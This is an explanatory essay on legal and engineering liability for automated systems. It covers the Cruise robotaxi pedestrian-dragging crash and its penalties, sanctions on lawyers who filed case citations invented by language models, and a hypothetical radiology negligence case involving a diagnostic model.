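
The first stop lasted a twentieth of a second. The car then travelled about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. A contractor at the scene saw blood and skin two to three car lengths from where the car ended up, which sounds further than 20 feet. But the woman was already under the car before it first stopped. Braking steadily from 18.6 mph, or 27.3 feet per second, it would have covered

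27.3 × 1.78 ÷ 2 ≈ 24 feet

between hitting her and stopping, so the two accounts are consistent.

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, combined the timelines from the two reports in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024). He noted that Cruise's remote-assistance staff in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact. One remembered seeing the woman on the hood and hearing the bumps. Another saw that the car was already pulling over. If the car had finished the manoeuvre, it might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

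### A correct manoeuvre after a wrong diagnosis

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash, but the car had got two facts about its surroundings wrong. The finding therefore does not establish that the car ran as designed.

Cruise's software chose its response to a collision partly by where on the car the impact occurred. It should have treated this one as frontal and made an emergency stop. But the woman was so low and so close to the bumper that the car's body hid all of her except one raised leg from its lidar, the laser sensors that measure distance. The software placed her at the side of the car and selected a milder response, an "outermost lane stop", in which the car drives to the edge of the road before stopping for good.

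The car was already in the outermost lane, so even pulling over should have required no movement. However, Cruise's digital map mislabelled the edge of the lane, so the software searched for somewhere else to stop. Either a correct diagnosis or a correct map would probably have kept the car still. Given both errors, the manoeuvre followed from Cruise's rules.

Cruise's rules were part of the problem. After a collision, its software treated every object that was not a vehicle as a vulnerable road user, meaning a person outside a vehicle. Exponent therefore concluded that the software's trouble recognising the woman as a pedestrian made no difference to what the car did next. This finding damages the defence more than it helps, because it means the car drove on under Cruise's own rules. Those rules allowed it to move after hitting something it treated as a person, at least when the impact seemed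 to be at the side, even though someone hit by the side of a car can also end up under its wheels.

The three senses of "as designed" therefore lead to different conclusions here. The computer executed its code properly, and the rule about side impacts was Cruise's deliberate choice, but the car's perception and map fell short of what Cruise wanted. Under American product law, the map error is closest to a manufacturing defect, because Cruise presumably meant to record the lane correctly, while the rule could only be a design defect. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023) estimated that all 950 recalled units had the defect, so it was not unique to this car. Cruise could call the software defective even though Exponent had found no fault in it, because Exponent was looking for something that had broken.

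### Hazards without a malfunction

The car industry's older standard for electronic safety, ISO 26262, deals with systems that malfunction. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers the "safety of the intended functionality", which concerns the risk that remains when every part works but the function is not good enough for the road. Such a weakness is called a functional insufficiency. The specification may be incomplete, like a pull-over rule that doesn't account for people under the car, or the performance may be too weak, like sensors that lose track of someone next to the bumper. The weakness causes harm only when a triggering condition exposes it, in this case a person lying low in front of the car.

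The standard sorts driving scenarios into four groups.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | The developer has tested the scenario and the car copes | The developer knows that the car may cause harm |
| Unknown | The car would cope, though nobody has checked | The car may cause harm, and nobody has realised it |

Developers shrink the known hazardous group by improving the car or restricting where it can drive, and the unknown hazardous group by looking for new hazards in simulations, on test tracks and on the road. They can never eliminate the unknown group, so they have to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

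Before October 2023, the San Francisco scenario seems to have been among Cruise's unknown hazardous scenarios. Afterwards, Cruise staff called tracking a pedestrian through such a crash "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". Koopman objects that a developer's sense of what is reasonable should not override methodical safety engineering. Three weeks later, Cruise did estimate that its collision software could contribute to another crash with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

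It had driven just over five million miles in total. If such crashes happen at random, once every R miles on average, the chance of meeting at least one in m miles is

1 − e^(−m/R)

If an event like this happens once every 10 million miles on average, the chance of seeing at least one in five million miles is 39%. If it happens once every 100 million miles, the chance is 5%. To have a 95% chance of seeing one, Cruise would have needed to drive between 30 million and 300 million miles, depending on the rate. Test driving was a poor way to find this hazard. An engineer could have found it much more cheaply by listing the places where a person might end up after a collision and putting a dummy in each.

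### When stopping or pulling over is dangerous

When a lift's cable goes slack, brakes clamp the lift to its rails, and the passengers are safe where they are. A road vehicle has no equivalent fail-safe, since any place it stops may be dangerous. When an automated vehicle cannot or should not continue its trip, it should reach a stable, stopped state that engineers call a minimal risk condition. Koopman warns that, despite the name, the risk need not be minimal. A car that stops in its lane may block an ambulance or get hit from behind, and a car that pulls over has to cross whatever lies between it and the kerb.

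Cruise's cars responded to their own malfunctions according to severity. A car with a moderate fault would pull over. One with a worse fault would slow gradually while steering away from places such as junctions, and one that had totally lost its main driving system would brake quickly in its lane. Pulling over safely requires accurate information about the car's surroundings, and this car's information was wrong. A much cruder check ended the dragging. The woman's body held back the left rear wheel, and the software stopped the car because that wheel was turning differently from the others, without having detected a person. Such a check is valuable because it shares so little with the perception system, just as Quoine's price band would have needed its own source of prices.

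Koopman suspects that Cruise's cars moved so readily because the company was under pressure to keep them out of the way, after they had repeatedly got stuck and blocked traffic in San Francisco. He recommends that a car wait briefly after a collision for a remote worker to look. Suppose that moving a car with someone under it does $10 million of harm, and that blocking a lane for a minute costs $1,000 in delays and the risk of a second crash. Waiting is cheaper whenever the chance that someone is underneath exceeds one in 10,000. The chance must be far higher once a car has hit something it treats as a pedestrian.

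Waiting for help can also cause trouble. On 20 December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had designed its cars to treat a dead light as a four-way stop, as human drivers should. But the cars sometimes asked a remote worker to confirm before they crossed. Waymo said a few days later that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that Saturday, but that a surge of requests had created a backlog. Some cars added to the jams while they waited for answers, and Waymo suspended its service. Because the cars share the same software, they can all hesitate at once, which disrupts traffic more than a single hesitant driver does.

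The two incidents call for different rules. A car that may have hit a person should stay put until somebody has checked, while one that meets a dead traffic light should usually be able to go ahead by itself. The CPUC's later settlement with Cruise, covered in The Drive's *GM's Cruise Will Pay a Measly $112K*, required monthly reports of minimal-risk stops that held up traffic. If a regulator counted only blocked lanes, companies would have a reason to move their cars too soon.

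### What a careful driver would have done

Exponent concluded that, after the impact, an alert person "would not have continued driving without further investigating the situation", and nobody seriously disputes this. California law also requires a driver to stop immediately after a crash that injures someone.

It is harder to say whether a careful driver would have hit the woman in the first place. She landed in the lane 0.78 seconds before the robotaxi hit her, and drivers take at least 1.1 seconds to respond even to a hazard they expect. Exponent also considered a driver who reacted when the Nissan hit her, 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did. It allowed two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, added just over a second to brake to a stop, and concluded that this driver would probably have hit her too.

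Adding the whole braking time overstates the difficulty of avoiding the woman, because a braking car takes longer to reach the same spot, so the time that matters is when braking starts. Exponent itself calculated that the robotaxi would have stopped short of her if it had requested braking 0.78 seconds before contact. A driver who responded to the Nissan's collision in two seconds would have braked 0.9 seconds before contact. The quickest drivers might therefore just have avoided her, provided they saw that collision and realised what it meant, but most drivers would not have.

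Koopman starts his comparison earlier. While the woman was crossing the robotaxi's lane, it accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because its software predicted that she would have left the lane by the time it arrived. California law requires a driver approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to slow down or take other action to protect them. If the car had held its speed for those 2.6 seconds, it would have been about 15 feet further back and 8 mph slower when she left its lane. She was crossing against the signal, and the police cited both her and the Nissan's driver. Drivers still owe care to people who cross when they shouldn't.

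Koopman also accuses Exponent of changing its standard of comparison. Exponent accepted a machine's confident prediction as a reason to accelerate towards a pedestrian, but excused the late braking because a human could not have braked sooner, even though the machine could have.

A similar argument arose in January 2026, when a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old who was crossing the road near a school in Santa Monica. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the crash happened at about 8.30 a.m. in a school zone, shortly after the car dropped off a passenger. Waymo said the car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph, and an attentive human would have hit the child at about 14 mph. That comparison starts when the child comes into view, but a careful driver might already have been going more slowly past a school at that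 hour.

### Who paid, and for what

Fortune (2024), citing a person with knowledge of the matter, reported that the woman settled with Cruise for between $8 million and $12 million. Because of the settlement, no court decided on what legal ground Cruise was liable. She could have sued it for negligence, as the operator, and for a design defect, as the developer. Cruise could have correctly replied that none of this would have happened without the Nissan, but the Nissan's driver did not make the robotaxi move off again. The woman would have found it harder to show which injuries came from the dragging and which from the two earlier impacts.

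The government penalties were for what Cruise told regulators. By the morning after the crash, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging. In meetings with regulators that day, staff tried to play the full video and let it "speak for itself". Poor internet connections interrupted the video in several meetings, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud. Cruise sent NHTSA the video the same day, but left the dragging out of the written reports it filed one day and nine days after the crash. NHTSA's *Consent Order* of September 2024 imposed a civil penalty for those omissions.

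Cruise had offered to pay the CPUC $75,000. The CPUC asked why Cruise should not pay $7,500 for each of the 15 days on which it had withheld the full details, and Claims Journal (2024) reported that Cruise agreed to pay that maximum, a total of $112,500.

| Consequence | Amount | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Settlement with the woman | $8–12 million (reported) | Her injuries |
| Software recall | 950 vehicles | Movement after a collision |
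| Suspension of California driverless permits | No fine | Unsafe vehicles and misrepresented safety information |
| CPUC penalty | $112,500 | Withheld information |
| NHTSA penalty | $1.5 million | Incomplete crash reports |
| Federal criminal fine | $500,000 | A false report |

The penalties for poor disclosure total $2,112,500, and no agency fined Cruise for the dragging itself. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) cited both the vehicles' performance and misrepresentation by the manufacturer as grounds for the suspension, which still allowed Cruise to test with a safety driver on board.

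Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and poor judgment, and found that the evidence did not establish intent to mislead regulators. Ten months later, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge that included such intent. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* describes an agreement to defer prosecution for three years if Cruise cooperated and improved its compliance.

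For the recall, Cruise wrote a software update that would have kept the car stationary on 2 October. The company never put its driverless fleet back on the road in California. NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2025, noting that Cruise had gone out of business (*ODI Resume*, 2025).

Cruise might have avoided most of the penalties by promptly disclosing what happened, but that would not have made the car safer. American regulators could fine the company a fixed amount for each day it failed to disclose. For the crash itself, they relied on a recall and left the pedestrian's compensation to be determined through her own claim.

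### A driver's duty for a computer

William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, and Koopman have proposed a way for injured people to avoid arguing about software. The law would recognise a "computer driver" that owes other road users the same duty of care as a human driver, and the manufacturer would be liable for any breach. A court would ask whether a person who drove as the car did would have been negligent. A video of the crash would therefore be more useful to the claimant than the source code, and the claimant, unlike the plaintiffs in Benavides, would not have to propose a better design.

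Under this rule Cruise would clearly have been liable for the dragging. The side-impact diagnosis and the faulty map would not have been a defence, because a human driver is not excused for dragging someone after misjudging where they fell. For the first impact, the result would depend on whether a court compared the car with a human driver only in the last second or also during its acceleration through the crosswalk.

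Judging a machine by the standard of a human driver can be too lenient. The robotaxi took about half a second longer to brake than it needed to, and the delay took away the woman's chance of avoiding the second impact. A human would have been even slower, so the computer driver would not have been negligent. She would have to rely on product liability instead, which Widen and Koopman would leave in place. A court would also have to decide what the hypothetical human driver could see. One of the robotaxi's cameras showed the woman's legs throughout the dragging, but someone in the driver's seat could not have seen them.

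Britain has adopted a human standard for a different purpose, deciding which vehicles may drive themselves. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles that aim for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for road safety to improve overall. The wording resembles that of Britain's driving offences, which measure people against a competent and careful driver. This standard is higher than that of the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones.

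Compensation in Britain does not depend on this standard. Under a 2018 Act, the insurer must pay when a self-driving vehicle causes an accident, even without proof that anyone was careless, and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. Cruise's reports would have been an obvious case to investigate under the 2024 Act, which makes it an offence for the companies responsible for these vehicles to withhold or falsify safety information, and a more serious offence if someone later dies or is seriously injured as a result.

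The British standard is only an outline so far. The Department for Transport called for evidence on the safety principles in June 2025 and planned to have the whole Act in operation in the second half of 2027, with permits for pilot taxi services before then. The Act does not specify whether a vehicle must match a careful driver in every manoeuvre or only in its overall record.

### Safer on average

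Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief executive at the time, called the crash an "extremely rare event" and weighed it against the company's overall record. Cruise counted it as the first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles. The objection is that even if that record was better than a human's, an average can hide acts that no licensed driver would commit. A taxi driver who dragged a passer-by down the street could not defend himself by citing years of clean driving, just as the radiologist's good record was no defence to missing an obvious tumour.

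Supporters of automated driving can answer that people also do things a robotaxi would not, as when the Nissan's driver hit a woman and fled. If a regulator banned any fleet that ever failed in a way no human driver would, it might keep human drivers on the road who are more dangerous than the robotaxis, and more people would die in familiar kinds of crash.

This is a good reason to let a safer fleet operate, but it does not explain why the woman should bear the cost of its failures. Making the operator pay for each unacceptable act does not wipe out the benefit of a good average, because a safer fleet already saves money on every crash it avoids. Cruise's own figures give a sense of the scale. If this failure cost $8 million once every 100 million miles, it would add

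$8 million ÷ 100 million = 8 cents a mile

and if it cost $12 million once every 10 million miles, it would add $1.20. The higher figure assumes that every such crash would be as bad as the one in San Francisco, which is unlikely. But even a few cents a mile across a large fleet would easily pay for a software update that keeps the car still. An update also reaches every car that shares the flaw, whereas a court that punishes one careless driver does little to improve the others.

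## Lawyers who filed citations invented by a language model

Courts have to deal one at a time with lawyers who cite nonexistent cases in their filings, because a software update cannot correct a lawyer's conduct. The invented cases typically come from language models, programs such as ChatGPT that generate text, and the models are usually working normally when they produce them.

### Why a working model invents a case

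A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates which tokens are likely to come next, given the text so far. Legal citations follow a strict pattern of party names, year, court and number, so a model trained on many of them can easily produce one for a case that doesn't exist. The model can't look the case up unless the developer has connected it to a database of judgments.

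An invented case can be cited with a real case's citation number, so checking only that the number is genuine would miss the problem. In the English case of Ayinde, a barrister cited "El Gendi v Camden", a nonexistent homelessness decision, with the number of a case about whether a charity owed business rates. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Transcript of judgment re contempt M00DD215* (2026) describes a court document with a similar mismatch.

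Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues (2026), in *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices*, argue that fabrication is partly predictable. They model a single attention head, the component that weighs earlier tokens when a model chooses the next one. They sort all text into four types and assign each a pair of numbers: neutral facts (0.4, −0.3), correct law (0.8, 0), an unsettled legal question (−0.2, −0.2) and falsehood (0.9, 0.5). At each step the model takes a weighted average of the text so far and outputs whichever type matches it best. From a short prompt it produces two tokens of fact, six of correct law and then a falsehood. The scores at that last step are

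correct law: 0.8 × 0.5898 ≈ 0.472

falsehood: 0.9 × 0.5898 − 0.5 × 0.1072 ≈ 0.477

This shows that a fixed rule can generate correct text and then a falsehood, without malfunction or randomness. But the result depends on numbers that the researchers chose. If the first number for falsehood were 0.7 instead of 0.9, the model would never output a falsehood. The paper also argues that the unsettled question destabilises the model, but by its own arithmetic, removing the two question tokens from the prompt makes the falsehood arrive sooner, after two tokens of correct law instead of six. It remains a conjecture that commercial models fail at a threshold anyone could calculate.

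Lawyers could foresee the problem without this theory, and a lawyer who knows that a tool invents cases has reason to check its citations, whatever the mechanism. England's solicitors' regulator warned in November 2023 that language models produce "highly plausible but incorrect results", and the Bar Council, which represents barristers, gave similar advice two months later. Guidance to English judges from October 2025, quoted in Counsel, a magazine for barristers, lists the models' statistical nature among the causes. Chief Judge Jennifer Elrod of the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit cited OpenAI's research for the point that fabrication arises from how developers train and build the models (Elrod, *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, 2026).

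### Ayinde and Al-Haroun

Frederick Ayinde was homeless and had chronic kidney disease. He asked the High Court to make the London borough of Haringey house him while it reviewed its decision that he was not a priority. Sarah Forey, a barrister still in training, drafted his grounds for Haringey Law Centre, a charity. She cited five cases that do not exist. She also wrote that the borough had to house him under a section of the Housing Act that only allows it to do so.

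Haringey's solicitor asked for copies of the cases on 4 February 2025. A month later the law centre replied, in words that Forey had drafted, that the errors were "cosmetic". At a hearing in April, Forey said that she had dragged one of the cases from her own list and that she kept copies in a box. Mr Justice Ritchie, in *R (Ayinde) v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025), rejected this because she could not have photocopied a case that did not exist. He ordered Forey and the law centre to pay Haringey £2,000 each. He asked "Why put a fake case in?" because he thought the argument about Ayinde's medical evidence was a good one.

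Two senior judges then considered the lawyers' conduct together with that of Abid Hussain, a solicitor in Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank, a claim for £89.4 million. Dame Victoria Sharp gave the court's decision in the second *R (Ayinde) v The London Borough of Haringey* judgment (2025). Hussain and his client, Al-Haroun, had relied on 45 citations, 18 of them to cases that did not exist. Many of the other cases cited did not contain the words quoted from them or had nothing to do with the dispute. One invented decision was attributed to Mrs Justice Dias, the judge who was reading the papers.

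Forey had changed her account by this second hearing. She said her list was electronic and she had deleted it on a senior colleague's advice. She denied using AI for research, but said she might have read AI-generated summaries in search results without realising what they were. Sharp thought Forey had either cited fake cases deliberately or used AI and denied it in a signed statement. The court did not decide which, so nobody has proved that a language model invented the five cases.

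The law centre's solicitor, Victor Amadigwe, said his staff relied on specialist barristers and had never checked their citations. Hussain said he had relied on research by his client, who admitted using public AI tools and had complete confidence in the results.

Sharp held that anyone who uses AI for legal research must check the results against an authoritative source before advising a client or addressing a court. Such sources include the National Archives' free collection of judgments, the official law reports and the databases of reputable publishers. The duty also applies to a lawyer who relies on someone else's AI research, just as a lawyer is responsible for a trainee's work. Sharp added that managing partners and heads of barristers' chambers must take practical steps to make sure lawyers carry out these checks.

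### From admonition to prison

| Sanction | When a court may use it | Ayinde and Al-Haroun |
|---|---|---|
| Public admonition | Seldom enough alone | Criticism by name in a public judgment |
| Wasted costs order | Improper, unreasonable or negligent conduct that cost the other side money | £2,000 each from Forey and the law centre |
| Striking out the case | Abuse of the court's process | Not used |
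| Referral to a regulator | Likely whenever a lawyer files false citations | Forey, Amadigwe and Hussain |
| Contempt proceedings, with up to two years in prison | The lawyer knew the material was false or did not honestly believe it | Threshold met for Forey, but no proceedings |
| Referral to the police, with a maximum of life imprisonment | Deliberate interference with justice | Not used |

Carelessness alone does not amount to contempt of court. Hussain avoided that charge because Sharp accepted that he had not known the cases were fake, and because an attempt to fool Dias with a fake judgment attributed to her "was always going to fail". Sharp decided against proceedings for Forey partly because Forey was so junior and partly because others may have failed to train and supervise her. Sharp warned that this leniency was not a precedent. Weeks earlier, another High Court judge had struck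 out an appeal because the appellant, a former solicitor, had cited 25 non-existent cases.

These sanctions enforce three professional duties, which are much the same in England and the United States. Competence requires lawyers to understand the tools they use and to get the law right. Supervision makes them accountable for work that others do on their behalf. Candour forbids misleading the court, but the two countries' rules on it differ. The American Bar Association's model rule prohibits statements that the lawyer knows to be false. Restrepo and colleagues therefore treat an unchecked citation as a failure of competence and diligence, which becomes a breach of candour if the lawyer learns the truth and keeps relying on the citation. English barristers must not mislead a court knowingly or recklessly. A barrister who cites a case without caring whether it exists, as Ritchie found Forey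 had done, may therefore breach the duty of candour as soon as the document is filed.

### From one case in 2023 to thousands

The best-known early case is Mata v. Avianca, an injury claim against an airline in New York. In 2023 the passenger's lawyers filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. When the judge demanded copies of the cases, they used ChatGPT to produce those too. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Damien Charlotin's database of such decisions, records a single $5,000 penalty, for which the two lawyers and their firm were jointly liable. The judge punished them mainly for standing by the fake cases after the cases were challenged.

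The judge also attached one of the fake opinions to his ruling as a warning. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that Westlaw and Lexis, the two main American legal databases, then loaded the opinion's full text and hyperlinked its citations, and the links led to other fake cases. Both databases removed the text within days.

Charlotin's list contained 1,455 decisions on 17 May 2026. By 10 October it had 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data. The list grew by about five decisions a day, though some may be older ones that Charlotin added late. People representing themselves account for 885 of the American entries and lawyers for 587. Entries involving American lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. The list includes warnings as well as penalties,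 and nobody can calculate an error rate from it, because the number of filings that relied on AI without anyone noticing is unknown.

Most penalties are modest. Vaquill calculated a median penalty of $3,000 for the American entries that involved a lawyer and recorded a sum. In Fletcher, decided in February 2026, a lawyer paid $2,500 for a brief with 16 invented quotations and five other serious misstatements, filed in an appeal against earlier sanctions on her own firm. Elrod found her answers to the court's questions evasive and said she would probably have received a lighter sanction if she had been candid. In Lnu v. Blanche, in June 2026, another federal appeals court ordered lawyers to pay $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. The largest sum in Vaquill's count is $110,204.38, from Couvrette v. Wisnovsky in Oregon. The court found that deleting the fake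 cases while keeping the statements of law they had supported was a cover-up.

### Blaming the tool, a colleague or the client

In the B2C2 case, the program's normal operation helped the seller because the court had to decide what its programmer knew. It helps a lawyer much less, because the lawyer's duty concerns the document they file. The cases against Amadigwe and Hussain also show why relying on a colleague or client is a poor excuse. Amadigwe had a clear letter from Haringey and still sent Forey's reply, changing only "I" to "we". Sharp thought it "extraordinary" that Hussain, a lawyer, had relied on his client for legal research.

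Courts have not penalised everyone involved in these cases. Sharp cleared the law centre's paralegal, who had passed everything to her supervisor and followed his instructions. A barrister who had read Al-Haroun's papers and advised against the application avoided a referral, partly because he had not put the material before the court. Markus Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes an American case in which the judge spared a firm that had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees, and made the lawyer pay $2,500 himself.

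A court relies on precedents because it can read them and see how far they apply, so an invented case is a problem even when the principle it is cited for is sound. Some litigants argue that they stated the law correctly even though the case was invented. Forey's side compared her citations to a mislabelled tin with the correct product inside. But she had misstated the Housing Act, and the real case she later offered in place of El Gendi concerned a different part of the section.

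The duty to check an AI system's output is hardest to defend for specialist research tools, because lawyers pay for them to get reliable law. The Sixth Circuit considered such a tool in *United States v. Farris* (2026). Staff working for Steven Howe, a court-appointed defence lawyer with 40 years' experience, uploaded documents to CoCounsel, Westlaw's AI product, to draft an appeal brief. Howe then worked on the draft for six hours. Every case in it was real, but three quotations did not appear in their sources, and the brief said the court had reversed a sentencing decision that it had in fact upheld. The judges refused to pay Howe for the appeal, removed him and referred him for possible discipline. They said that lawyers must understand a tool's weaknesses even when it comes from a trusted provider.

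These tools usually search a database first and give the model the documents they find, which reduces invention but does not eliminate it. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues that measured error rates of 17% to 33%. Those figures are shares of answers, not of citations, and they count both made-up cases and real cases that do not support the point. The tests date from 2024, so current products may do better.

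A lawyer can reasonably rely on a specialist tool to suggest cases, and on a publisher's database for the text of a judgment. Sharp counted such databases as authoritative sources. The same company may sell both products, but Westlaw's copy of a judgment is good evidence of what a court said, while a paragraph CoCounsel writes about the judgment is not. The American Bar Association accepts that the amount of checking depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer sorting documents for internal use might check only a sample of the output. Probably no tool is good enough to justify filing a quotation that nobody has compared with its source, since the comparison takes a minute or two.

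### When the client can claim

Sanctions protect the courts, and a wasted costs order compensates the opponent. A client who wants money from their own lawyer generally has to sue for negligence and prove that the lawyer fell below the professional standard (the Bolam test in England) and that this caused a loss. Ayinde would have had trouble proving a loss, because he got his accommodation. Farris had to wait for a new lawyer to file new briefs, but a delay is hard to value.

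The loss is much clearer when a judge ends the case. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* covers a New York lawyer whose false citations led a federal judge to impose case-terminating sanctions. The judge later ordered him to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them. Suppose that a client had a 40% chance of winning £100,000 before a judge struck out the claim. An English court would usually value the lost chance at

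0.40 × £100,000 = £40,000

An American court would usually ask whether the client would probably have won, so a client with a 40% chance of winning would get nothing. If the case was hopeless, neither court would award much, however bad the lawyer's conduct was.

### Claims against the maker of the tool

No court has settled whether the developer of a legal research tool is liable for invented citations. Restrepo and colleagues point to Nazario v. ByteDance (2025), in which a New York trial court allowed product-liability claims about a social media company's algorithm to proceed. Nazario is a weak precedent here because strict product liability mainly covers injury and property damage, and a lawyer or client who relies on a fake case normally loses only money.

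The lawyer's better claim is in contract, but its strength depends mostly on the terms. A vendor that promised only to provide access to a model, disclaimed accuracy and capped its liability at the subscription price would owe little. English courts can refuse to enforce an unreasonable exclusion in a business's standard terms, but a court may well find it reasonable to expect lawyers to check citations. As in the Clements case, however, a disclaimer might not protect a company that had advertised its tool as free of invented citations.

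A prominent warning would help the vendor defend a claim of failure to warn and make it harder for the lawyer to justify not checking. It would not excuse the vendor if its tool put quotation marks around words it had not found in any judgment, since a developer could program the tool to compare each quotation with the source. Claimants would also have to show that the tool produced the error. Howe blamed AI for the false quotations, but he had spent hours editing the draft, and the legal technology group EDRM, in *“Hallucinations” by West’s CoCounsel?*, questioned whether CoCounsel had invented them. The tool's original output, if kept, would show whether it had. Even if it had, the vendor would argue that the lawyer's failure to check was the real cause of the loss.

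### Checking 30 citations

Citations from a language model are unusually easy to check because the cases are public and often free to read. This estimate of the cost of checking a brief with 30 citations and 15 quotations assumes a lawyer who costs £200 an hour and plausible times for each step.

| Step | Time | Cost | What it would have caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open each authority at its source and match the name, court, date and number | 30 × 1 minute | £100 | The five fake cases in Ayinde and the 18 in Al-Haroun |
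| Read the passage and confirm that it supports the point | 30 × 8 minutes | £800 | The misdescribed decisions in Farris |
| Compare each quotation word for word | 15 × 2 minutes | £100 | The invented quotations in Farris and Fletcher |
| Total | 5 hours | £1,000 | |

If one citation in 100 is false, the chance that a brief with 30 of them contains at least one is

1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 26%

At that rate, the check is worth its cost if filing a false citation costs more than about £3,850 on average, including the times when nobody notices. The lawyers in Ayinde paid £4,000 in wasted costs alone, before the cost of a second hearing and the regulators' investigations. £1,000 also overstates the extra expense of checking, because much of it pays for reading the cases, which a competent lawyer would have done without the tool.

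Checking a sample of citations is a poor substitute for checking them all. If one of the 30 citations is false, a lawyer who checks ten has a one in three chance of finding it, and automation bias makes it tempting to stop after a run of genuine ones. The check must also be independent of the tool. The lawyers in Mata went back to ChatGPT to check its citations, which is like asking DNV to approve a design based on DNV's own faulty formula. Sharp similarly doubted a tribunal's suggestion that users could reduce the risk by telling a model not to answer when unsure. Software that looks up each citation in a database of judgments can do the first and third steps with little effort, but a lawyer still has to decide whether the case supports the argument.

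The last part of the check is a named person's signature. Florida's Supreme Court amended its rules in May 2026 to require filings to verify that the authorities in them exist and that the citations are accurate. The Fifth Circuit decided against a certificate for AI-assisted filings in 2024 because lawyers already had a duty to file accurate documents. That is true, but a certificate also prevents a barrister and a solicitor from each assuming that the other has checked. It does not guarantee that anyone has read the cases. The lawyer in Brinsa's example chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and when he learned that his quotations were false, he removed the quotation marks and left the inaccurate descriptions in place. A signed list of where the checker opened each authority and which paragraph supports the point would be harder to complete without checking the authorities.

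## A diagnostic model that is wrong, and the doctor who follows or overrides it

Radiologists, the doctors who read medical scans, can't check a diagnostic model's answer the way a lawyer checks a citation by opening the case, because often only a biopsy or a later scan shows whether the patient had cancer. Few claims over these models have reached judgment, so this section uses an invented case to show how the law would probably apply.

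### An error within the stated rate

An NHS Trust, a public body that runs hospitals in England, buys an approved model that reads chest scans and marks each one as clear or suspicious. The developer states that about 2% of the model's results are wrong. In a year the model reads 10,000 scans and gets 200 wrong, as stated. One of the 200 shows a tumour three centimetres across in a man's right lung, and the model marks it clear. The radiologist sees that result, looks over the scan quickly and reports it clear too. Nine months later another doctor finds the tumour, which has spread.

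The model ran as designed and met its specification, but a competent radiologist who read the scan carefully would have seen the tumour. NHS patients have no contract with the hospital, so the man would have to sue the radiologist, the Trust or the developer in tort.

An English court would have few precedents, but it could consult the Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms, which the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published in July 2026. Six barristers wrote it with help from a wider group of experts. The Ministry of Justice supports the taskforce and a senior judge, Sir Geoffrey Vos, chairs it, according to Fountain Court's *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026). The statement is not law, and the taskforce warned against relying on it in any particular case, as law firm Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) points out. But English judges have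 adopted the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts, according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?*. The taskforce concluded that judges can deal with AI by extending existing law case by case.

### The claim against the radiologist

The radiologist owes the patient the same duty of care whether she uses AI or reads scans by eye. To decide whether she breached it, the court would need expert evidence of what a reasonable professional would have done with that scan. The taskforce described the standard as "profession-specific, task-specific, and situation-specific", and Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) concludes that the Bolam test still applies. Under that test, she would need to show that a responsible body of radiologists might have reported the scan clear, which she probably could not do for a large,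 visible tumour. The model's matching result does not help her, because it is not a body of professional opinion.

She could argue instead that it was reasonable to trust a tool with a 2% error rate. The taskforce thought professionals are likely to be negligent if they fail to investigate a tool before using it or to oversee its results. They also need an adequate understanding of the tool. The radiologist should know how often the model is wrong, what kinds of tumour it misses and which patients the developer tested it on, but she does not need to understand its weights. If the instructions warned that the model often overlooked tumours behind the collarbone, for instance, she should have looked there herself.

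Hindsight would work against her. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin on how hard it is to convince jurors that a miss was excusable once somebody has pointed out the abnormality. A fairer test would mix the scan with others and give them to radiologists who do not know the outcome. But the experts would have to decide whether those radiologists should see the model's wrong result first, as she did. If nearly all of them found the tumour without seeing that result, but only half found it after seeing it, she would say that her colleagues would have done no better in her position. The patient would answer that a profession that knows about this effect has to guard against it, and that under Bolitho a judge can reject a practice with no logical basis.

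A radiologist could also be negligent for not using AI. The taskforce gives the example of a radiologist who doesn't use a system that is highly effective at finding tumours and available at a reasonable cost. The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers (2026), in its response *Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms*, worried that a similar example in the draft was "overly simplistic". It argued that a tool becomes part of the required standard only after large studies have shown its benefit and clinical guidelines recommend it. That seems right. An employed radiologist also rarely decides what her hospital buys, so a claim against the Trust would be more appropriate. Berz, in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, tries to define when clinicians may, must or must not rely on a system that outperforms them. She distinguishes what clinicians can learn about a system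 before a hospital adopts it from whether they can interpret its results afterwards.

### The claim against the hospital

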